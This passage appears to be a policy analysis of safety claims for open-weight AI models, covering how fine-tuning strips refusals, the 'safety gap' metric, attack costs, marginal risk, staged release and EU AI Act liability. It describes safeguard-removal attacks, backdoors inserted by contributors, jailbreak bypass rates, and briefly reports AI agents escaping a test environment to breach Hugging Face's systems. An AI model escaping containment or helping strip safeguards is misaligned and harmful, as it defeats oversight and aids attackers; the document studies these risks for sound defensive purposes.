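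The company's staff tested the models for dangerous knowledge and for the ability to use it in realistic settings. Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling, including FAR.AI, which covered weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research, which covered deception and sabotage. The company also ran a fine-tuning study to find out what the models could do in the worst case. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

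Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes using "refusal-suppressed variants" to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. The company's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) describes the same method and reaches the same conclusion. But neither card gives the variants' scores, so readers can't tell whether the models were far below their open rivals on dangerous tasks or almost level with them.

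The safety scores in Inkling's card don't show what the model could do for an attacker who removed its refusals. On StrongREJECT, which the card uses to measure how well a model avoids harmful answers, all nine open and closed models in the comparison score between 98.0% and 99.8%. These models differ widely in ability, and presumably in how much they could help such an attacker, but StrongREJECT doesn't measure those differences because it tests the models with their refusals in place.

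Thinking Machines also recognised that releasing a model can add risk even if the model is no more capable than its rivals. It considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, ease of customisation or accessibility would make existing harmful capabilities easier to use.

Inkling-Small brought ability similar to Inkling's within reach of many more people because it can run on much less hardware. The full-precision version of Inkling needs 16 H200 processors, which would cost about $110 an hour at November's rental price. A compressed version of Inkling-Small runs on two, for about $14 an hour. The small model slightly outscores the large one on several tests of programming and reasoning, though it recalls fewer facts. Someone who compared only the scores would conclude that Inkling-Small added little to Inkling.

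### Developers who test only the released version

Testing models with their safeguards removed was uncommon in 2025. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what three major developers of open models had published. Meta reported assessing its Llama models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but gave no methods or results. Alibaba published a short safety evaluation of Qwen-2.5, covering subjects such as crime and fraud. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations of its R1 model. The researchers found no sign that Meta or Alibaba had tried to remove the safeguards before testing.

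Developers may have done more than they published, but outsiders can't rely on an unpublished test.

### Measuring the safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI built tools that let developers test an open model before and after removing its safeguards. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as its ability to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests. The safety gap is how much this capability rises when someone removes the safeguards.

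Ideally, testers would pose realistic dangerous requests and have experts check the answers. The researchers know of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They therefore estimate the capability from two simpler measurements:

E = A × C

Here A is the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects that the model gets right, and C is the share of open-ended harmful requests that it complies with. To find A, they look at the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D, so a refusal doesn't hide what it knows. The safety gap is then

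G = A₁ · C₁ − A₀ · C₀

where 0 marks the released model and 1 the stripped one.

The researchers measured the safety gap in Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. Fifty-one harmful examples were enough for the fine-tuning attack. The gap widened as the models got larger. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, FAR.AI's summary of the work, points to a likely reason, which is that larger Llama models answered more questions about hazardous chemistry correctly, so removing their refusals exposed more knowledge.

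The formula makes this clear. If stripping the safeguards leaves accuracy unchanged, the gap is A · (C₁ − C₀), and it grows with accuracy even when the refusals are equally strong and equally easy to remove. The figures below are invented:

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance, before and after | Effective capability, before and after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, strict | 0.4 | 10%, 90% | 0.04, 0.36 | 0.32 |
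| Large, strict | 0.8 | 10%, 90% | 0.08, 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Large, lax | 0.8 | 60%, 90% | 0.48, 0.72 | 0.24 |

The lax model has the smallest gap, but it is as dangerous after stripping as the strict model of the same size, and far more dangerous before. A small gap can mean that a model has little capability or that it never refused much. Someone deciding whether to release a model should therefore look first at its capability after stripping. The gap is more useful for showing how misleading a test of the released version would be.

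The estimate is rough in other ways. A model that knows nothing but complies with every request gets an effective capability of about 0.25 from guessing, even though its answers are worthless. Multiplying the two shares also assumes that a model answers dangerous requests as accurately as exam questions. The trend with model size is more reliable than any single figure, but the largest model in the study has about a seventh of Kimi K3's parameters.

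### Tampering as a test for untried attacks

Removing safeguards can also help developers estimate the effect of attacks that nobody has tried. Testing a model with any set of prompt attacks gives only a lower bound on how badly it can behave, because someone may later find a better prompt. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) investigates how to estimate what such a prompt could achieve.

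In one study, researchers took models from which developers had tried to remove harmful knowledge and attacked them with five methods that change only the prompt and six tampering methods that change the weights or internal activity. A model's resistance to one attack was a good indicator of its resistance to others. The success of the tampering attacks predicted the success of prompt attacks left out of the calculation. The estimates were usually conservative, because tampering was at least as successful as the prompt attacks.

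This makes fine-tuning a useful stress test even for a model the developer will never release. If a few steps of training can't bring out a dangerous ability, a clever prompt probably can't either. But this pattern was observed with the five prompt attacks in the study, and it may not hold for a future attack that works quite differently. It also gives no upper bound on what tampering itself can bring out.

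### The case for judging marginal risk

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both gave weight to marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counts closed models and other technologies among the existing alternatives to compare a release with. In symbols, marginal risk is

M = R₁ − R₀

where R₁ is the expected harm if the developer releases the model and R₀ is the expected harm if it doesn't.

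Supporters of this approach argue that a release should be judged only by the harm it causes. If an attacker can already get the same help from another free model, withholding this one prevents no harm. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* makes this point about models that only reproduce capabilities already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Judging marginal risk also keeps restrictions proportionate, since a rule based on the mere possibility of misuse could forbid models that add nothing for attackers but a lot for everyone else.

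Withholding a model has real disadvantages. Companies and hospitals can run an open model on their own machines without sending private data to a provider. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) credits open models with enabling research and giving more people access to powerful tools. Thinking Machines argues that people who know a job should be able to shape the AI that does it, and that open weights let outsiders inspect and revise the choices a model's developers made. The company also argues that without strong open models, the expertise to train and deploy AI could become concentrated in a few laboratories. Safety research benefits too, since most of the work on tamper resistance, including TamperBench, depends on models whose weights researchers can change.

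In security, open weights may help defenders as well as attackers. Thinking Machines gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which in April 2026 found thousands of previously unknown software flaws across every major operating system and browser. A comparable open model would help organisations find and fix flaws in their own systems, but it would also help attackers exploit unfixed systems. Thinking Machines considers the net effect uncertain, so it opposes releasing weights indiscriminately.

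Much of the disagreement about marginal risk is about R₀, especially how closed models count towards it. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what attackers could get by evading the deployed model's safeguards or by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. This assumes that o3's safeguards are no obstacle. If filters, bans and monitoring stop many attackers, R₀ is lower than the comparison implies, and an equally capable open model adds more risk. A developer who counts closed models as alternatives therefore needs evidence about what attackers actually get from them. The comparison should also carry less weight as closed models' safeguards improve.

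Other open models are a better baseline because attackers can remove their safeguards in the same way. But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what already exists. Without that comparison, a developer that calls its marginal risk small is relying on a guess for R₀.

### Many small steps

Small marginal risks can add up, which the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "boiling frog" problem. Each release adds only a little to what is already available, then becomes part of the baseline for the next. Developers could eventually release something that nobody would have accepted in a single step.

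Small increases in capability could add up quickly over successive releases. In OpenAI's study, retrained gpt-oss beat DeepSeek R1-0528 by three to five points on the SecureBio tests, and OpenAI considered the model's addition small. If five developers in turn each released a model four points better than the last, the final one would be 20 points above the starting point, yet every developer could truthfully call its own step small. Measurement error could also hide a real increase, since some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error of several points.

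Wallace and colleagues raise the same concern and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* recommends that companies or regulators first establish a stable threshold for tolerable risk. OpenAI's High threshold works this way in principle, because it depends on what a model enables a novice to do and not on which models came before. A developer could also freeze its baseline and compare each new model with what was available on a fixed date. A 20-point gain since that date would then be counted in full, even if it was spread over many releases.

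A fixed threshold is hardest to defend once someone else has crossed it. If a rival has published a model that gives novices serious help with a biological weapon, a second developer can argue that withholding its own similar model would give up the benefits and prevent no harm. This is the strongest form of the marginal-risk argument, and a fixed threshold doesn't refute it. But the second model could still add risk by being cheaper to run, easier to fine-tune or better at one step of the task, and its release would make taking down the first model less useful.

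The other main reply is that society can become harder to harm. Better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve, for example if organisations fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. Thinking Machines plans to release capable models in stages and give defenders early access. In August 2026, it offered grants of up to $50,000 in computing credits for research on the safety of open models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*). Such defences lower the risk from every model already in circulation, which safeguards inside a new model cannot do.

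However, a developer can't control how fast other people improve their defences. Thinking Machines acknowledges that each time it widens access, even to help defenders, more people can misuse the model. The stages of its own releases can be short. It launched Inkling 2 Small on November 5, 2026 as a hosted model, which customers could fine-tune but not download, and planned to publish the weights the following week, once outside testing was complete. A week's delay lets testers stop a release if they find something alarming, but gives defenders very little time to prepare.

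The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends scaling testing to how a model compares with the closed frontier, with the most intensive testing for an open model that exceeds it. It also recommends that developers repeat the relevant tests whenever they materially change the training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release. But better attack methods can make the old result obsolete even if the developer changes nothing. By then the weights are already public and can't be recalled, so a new test can only inform later releases.

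## Which limited safety claims hold once the attacker has the weights?

A developer that publishes a model's weights, or fears that someone will steal them, can make five kinds of safety claim. Each depends on something the developer may not be able to control.

| Claim | What it takes for granted | What would refute it | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can remove the safeguard | No change to the weights will ever work | One successful attack | No |
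| Nobody can remove it within budget B | Every relevant attacker has at most B and has to do the work alone | A cheaper attack, or a stripped copy online | Seldom for refusals in open models; sometimes against accidents and secretive attackers |
| Even without it, the model can't give serious help with harm H | The developer's testers got as much out of the model as any attacker will | A retrained version that gives such help | For a time |
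| Release adds little to existing risk | Attackers can already get similar help | Evidence that they couldn't | Depends on the baseline |
| Only vetted people can fine-tune the model | The weights stay secret | A theft or a leak | Until the weights get out |

### "Nobody can remove the safeguard"

This claim covers every possible change to the weights, so a single working attack refutes it. TamperBench reports one for each of its 21 models. Testing couldn't establish the claim for a new model, because people who hold the weights can keep training until little of the original is left. Casper and colleagues conclude that practical defences can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous", so a developer has to argue about how onerous the attack would be.

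### "Nobody can remove it within budget B"

Suppose that removing a safeguard costs $200, and that the person who does it posts the result online. If 1,000 people use that copy, the attack has cost 20 cents for each of them. In general, the cost per user is

c = F / n + d

where F is the cost of removing the safeguard, n is the number of people who use the result, and d is what each pays to obtain a copy, which is close to zero for a download. If a better safeguard raised F to $10,000, each user's share would still be only $10. To make all 1,000 users face the original $200, removal would have to cost $200,000.

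In practice, one person pays the whole cost of the attack, and everyone after that needs only a download and the hardware to run the model. The relevant budget is therefore that of the best-resourced person willing to publish. That person may intend no harm. Hobbyists remove a model's safeguards because refusals annoy them, and companies do it because customers will pay. A company with 10,000 customers could recover the cost of a $1 million attack by charging each of them $100.

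Copies stripped of refusals can appear soon after a release. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August 2026 and planned to publish the weights two weeks later, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). The start-up Abliteration released its stripped version around the start of September. Takedowns help only a little. Stokel-Walker reports that the maker of the model that Hugging Face removed was still offering another stripped version of GLM-5.3 there in November to anyone who accepted its conditions.

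A costly safeguard can also help by reducing the number of people who are able to remove it. If N people can afford the attack, and each independently has a 1% chance of carrying it out and publishing the result, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99ᴺ

Publication is almost certain with 1,000 such people, but the chance falls to 63% with 100 and about 10% with 10. Raising the cost of an attack therefore achieves little until it excludes nearly everyone who might publish. The safeguards that researchers have tested on small models are far from doing this, since attacks on them cost between a few dollars and a few hundred.

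### When the budget still matters

A published copy of a modified model helps only people who want the same modification. Many people want a model that doesn't refuse, so someone will probably strip the refusals from any popular model and publish the result. Far fewer want to teach a filtered model dangerous virology, and those who do have good reason not to share their work. Each such group has to pay for its own data, engineering and computing, so a budget claim could hold against them. The protection is weaker where the missing knowledge has legitimate uses, because a biologist might, in good faith, add viral data to an open model for vaccine research and publish it.

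Some attackers may also distrust copies made by strangers. Casper and colleagues warn that open models often pass through many hands, and that any contributor can insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. A cautious group might prefer to remove the safeguards from the original model, and would then have to do all of that work itself.

A claim that refusals survive a stated amount of ordinary training can be true and useful to a company that fine-tunes a model on its own records. The company isn't looking for a copy with the refusals removed, so the sharing of such copies doesn't affect its risk of removing refusals by accident.

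A safeguard that eventually fails can still delay attackers. The best evidence of how useful a delay can be comes from a model whose developer withheld the weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. According to the paper, GLM-5.3 made comparable skills available to everyone about five months after Anthropic announced its model. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that restriction works, and the count doesn't include how many of the vulnerabilities were fixed. Even so, five months is far longer than any tested safeguard would have provided, since the longest attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models took 17 hours of computing.

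Falling costs shorten the delay. If a developer wants to keep out an attacker with $10,000 for three years, and the cost of an attack falls by a factor of 1.4 each year, the attack has to cost 10,000 × 1.4³, or about $27,000, on the day of release. If better training methods bring the yearly factor to 4.2, it has to cost about $740,000. Costs don't fall steadily, and the rental price of an H200 processor rose in the autumn of 2026. But even after that rise, the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models cost $234, less than a hundredth of $27,000.

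### "Even without the safeguard, the model can't give serious help"

A claim that a model lacks dangerous capabilities even after fine-tuning doesn't depend on safeguards, so it can still be true when attackers can cheaply remove them and share the result. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss supports a claim of this sort for August 2025. Such a claim assumes that the developer's testers got as much out of the model as any later attacker will, which becomes less likely every month after release.

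An attacker can become able to do more with a model over time even if the published weights never change. New training data can appear, including data that someone else has paid to collect, and training methods improve. A model that lacks a fact can look it up with a better search tool, and agent software lets it make many attempts at a task and check its own work. Casper and colleagues note that a little fine-tuning and repeated reasoning have already raised models well above their advertised abilities. AI also reduces the skill an attacker needs, since a newer model can write the training code for an older one and find out why a run failed.

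Z.ai's models show how quickly a finding can go out of date. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated July 8, judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June 16. By mid-August Z.ai had launched GLM-5.3, which has the same base model and differs only in its later training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reports that Z.ai measured a rise from 24.4% to 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on hardened software. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the later training.

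The example shows that the base model could support much more hacking skill than GLM-5.2 displayed. A test of GLM-5.2 with only its refusals removed would have missed this. Z.ai had its own training environments and far more resources than most attackers, so the example doesn't show that an outsider with GLM-5.2's weights could have done the same.

How long an inability claim lasts depends on its margin. If a stripped model scores 30 points below the level at which it would give serious help, and better methods add 10 points a year, the claim should last about three years. A single 30-point improvement, like the one between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, would use up the whole margin. A developer could publish the margin, the date and a schedule for retesting so that readers would at least know when to stop relying on the result, but could not recall the weights if a retest failed.

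### "Release adds little to the existing risk"

A claim about marginal risk depends on which models the release is compared with. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, so its developer couldn't have pointed to an equally capable open rival. The same is true of GLM-5.3 in hacking, where it scored 22 points higher on ExploitBench than Kimi K3, though about 24 points lower than the closed Claude Mythos 5. Its release added a lot of risk compared with other open models, and it added little compared with closed ones only if attackers could get the same help from those.

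Fasano and colleagues report that in simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked against Claude models with safeguards. They conclude that the release of GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious actors can do. In *GLM-5.3*, an article on the Donweb blog, Blanco (2026) reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview.

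Blanco also reports a counterargument from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after the weights came out. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but not strong evidence that the marginal risk is small, because victims may take months to notice an intrusion and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

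### "Only vetted people can fine-tune the model"

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer claim that only vetted people have fine-tuning access. For a closed model, the claim can hold as long as the weights stay secret and the vetted people are honest. It fails if an outsider steals the weights or an employee leaks them. Sharing the weights damages this claim the most, because a single theft followed by publication would give everyone access.

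The claim therefore needs its own stated attacker. Security specialists grade the protection of weights by the kind of attacker it should stop, from amateurs to criminal gangs to the best-resourced state operations. A company might truthfully claim that it can keep out a criminal gang but be unable to stop a determined intelligence service.

There is little public evidence of how well models are protected against theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed thefts, but this is only mildly reassuring because a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to hide it. AI agents have also begun to break into AI companies' systems. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, agents that OpenAI was evaluating in the summer of 2026 escaped their test environment and breached Hugging Face's infrastructure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that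 the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure against theft, but this requirement does not show that the protections work.

The risk of theft also accumulates over time. If the chance were 5% a year, it would be about 14% over three years. A developer can limit the risk by deleting the weights of models it no longer offers.

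A company that relies on keeping its model's weights secret should still measure what the model can do without safeguards. If the model without them gives little help with serious harm, a theft is mainly a commercial loss. If it gives a lot of help, the safety case depends almost entirely on the company's security.

### What a developer can still check

A safety case for a hosted model can rely on the developer fixing problems after deployment. Once the weights are public, the developer can still find out that an assumption has failed, but can rarely do much about it.

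| Assumption | Can the developer check it after release? | What can the developer still do? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the safeguard costs more than B | Yes, by trying new attacks on its own copy | Warn others; change the next model |
| The stripped model can't help with harm H | Yes, by retraining and retesting it | Warn the people who defend against H |
| Attackers have similar alternatives | Largely, by testing rival models | Change its plans for later releases |
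| Nobody has published a stripped copy | Partly, by searching public sites | Ask the site to remove it |
| Nobody is misusing a private copy | No | Almost nothing |

Casper and colleagues describe tools that researchers are developing to trace modified models. These include watermarks, which are identifying marks that a developer builds into a model, and methods that infer from the weights which model descends from which. They could show that an anonymous upload is a modified copy of a known model. Watermarks that depend on special software during generation are easy to switch off, so more durable ones have to be in the weights themselves. None of these methods helps find a copy on a private machine.

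Without these checks, the developer's safety case for an open model has to show before release that the model will stay acceptable even under attacks that nobody has invented yet. This forecast needs a wider margin than a claim the developer can correct later.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can keep some assumptions revocable for longer by widening access gradually. It might start with selected testers, then offer a hosted model, then hosted fine-tuning, and publish the weights last. It can reverse every step but the last, as UK AISI notes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

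Waiting has a smaller downside than it seems, because a developer can release a withheld model later. Thinking Machines points out that such a model may become less risky as defences improve. The company's rule is to choose the most open option the evidence supports at each stage. It adds that the stages have to move quickly, or what defenders learn will no longer be relevant.

Hosted fine-tuning serves a different purpose as a stage before an open release than as a permanent product. Casper and colleagues observe that a developer preparing for an open release usually won't want to restrict the training data, because it wants to see what people will do once they have the weights. They expect that attackers would then have little reason to disguise their data. But an attacker who knows the weights will be released could wait a few weeks and leave no record, so a trial period without serious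 misuse is weak evidence that the release will be safe.

Z.ai's two-week delay in publishing GLM-5.3's weights is a recent example. Before the release, the company let selected security partners test the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Judging by the bypass rates that Fasano and colleagues later measured, the delay didn't produce strong safeguards. Stronger refusals would have made little difference, and the tests could have made much difference only if they had led Z.ai to withhold the weights.

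Some technical methods fall between hosting a model and publishing it, and Casper and colleagues review three:

- Split deployment puts some of the model's layers on the user's machine and keeps the rest on the developer's server. The two have to communicate for every word the model writes, which slows it down, and attackers can often reconstruct a small missing part.
- Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips, which many users don't have.
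- Homomorphic encryption lets a user run an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3's size.

With split deployment, the developer can still cut off access, because the attacker never holds all the weights. For the same reason, Casper and colleagues don't count any of the three as an open-weight release.

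### Who answers for a modified model?

If someone removes a model's safeguards and someone else uses it to cause harm, at least three parties might bear some responsibility: the original developer, the person who modified the model and the site that hosts it. The EU's AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", normally whoever develops a model and puts it on the market. A person who modifies a model can become the provider of the new version.

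Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, and a third of 10²³ for other models.

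Tested attacks are far smaller:

| Attack or budget | Operations | Threshold | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest attack on a *Deep Ignorance* model | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.0 × 10²² | 0.2% |
| The same attack with 40 full trials | 6.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.0 × 10²² | 7% |
| $1 million of rented H200 time | About 2.9 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 9% |

The last row uses November prices, the speed that O'Brien and colleagues reached in pretraining, and the fallback threshold for a model with systemic risk. The attack would have had to be about 600 times as long, and would have cost roughly $140,000, to cross the threshold in the first row. The comparison only illustrates the proportions, because the *Deep Ignorance* models took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, so the Commission wouldn't normally count them as general-purpose models.

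The European Commission set a relative threshold because the same modification takes more computing on a larger model. It expects modifications above the threshold to change a model significantly, and it acknowledges that few now qualify. That reasoning works for a company that adds abilities through long training, but it works badly for safeguards, which an attacker can remove with ten examples. Removing them could arguably count as a significant change in systemic risk, however little computing it takes. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interprets the guidelines as calling for case-by-case assessment. But the Commission's FAQ states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they exceed the one-third threshold. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only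 the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Someone who spends $200 removing a model's safeguards therefore probably doesn't become its provider. Even a modifier who crosses the threshold has limited duties, such as documenting the changes and the new training data, unless the original model had systemic risk. The site hosting the files isn't the provider either, because the Commission assigns that role to the developer who uploads the model.

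Publishing the weights doesn't exempt the original developer of a model with systemic risk from the duty to assess and reduce its risks, and since August 2, 2026 the European Commission has been able to impose fines. Safeguards don't take a model out of this category, because the Commission holds that a model with mitigations still poses the risk. The Commission also justifies placing duties on those who make large modifications by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how they will change the risk. But the developer can easily foresee that someone will cheaply remove the model's refusals, so by the same reasoning its risk assessment should cover this, although the guidelines don't say so explicitly.

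Under other parts of the Act, someone who turns an AI system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting it for a regulated use, may become its provider, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). A newer rule covers systems that create sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent. It bans placing these systems on the EU market without reasonable measures to prevent such images, and providers had until December 2, 2026 to comply, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Regulators may have to decide whether a safeguard that anyone can cheaply remove counts as "reasonable". This matters in practice because modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse images of children, as Casper and colleagues report.

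### Are bounded claims worth making?

One argument for limited safety claims is that an unlimited claim is false for every capable open model, and making no claim leaves users and regulators to guess. Stated limits also give critics something to test. Qi, Wei and colleagues chose RepNoise and TAR for their experiments because the developers of both had clearly defined their attackers and described when the safeguards would fail. The TAR team then narrowed its claim from 5,000 fine-tuning steps to hundreds, a correction that a vaguer claim might have escaped. Limits also help people choose a safeguard that suits their purpose, so a company worried about accidents can use one that wouldn't stop a determined attacker.

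Critics can reply that people remember the claim and forget its limits. Qi, Wei and colleagues warn that flawed tests can create a false sense of security and affect decisions about policy and deployment. The claim may also cover the wrong attacker, if someone with more resources is going to publish a copy with the safeguards removed. And a claim limited to biological knowledge can miss new harm in other areas. The first TAR model for biology gave harmful answers to 29.9% of requests on a general test, compared with 4.3% for the undefended Llama, and the corrected version still gave them to 18.8%.

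The critics have the better argument about refusals in a popular open model, because most attackers will never need to spend the stated budget. The defenders' case is stronger for accidental damage and for specialised knowledge that few people would restore and publish, because the people the claim covers would then have to do the training themselves.
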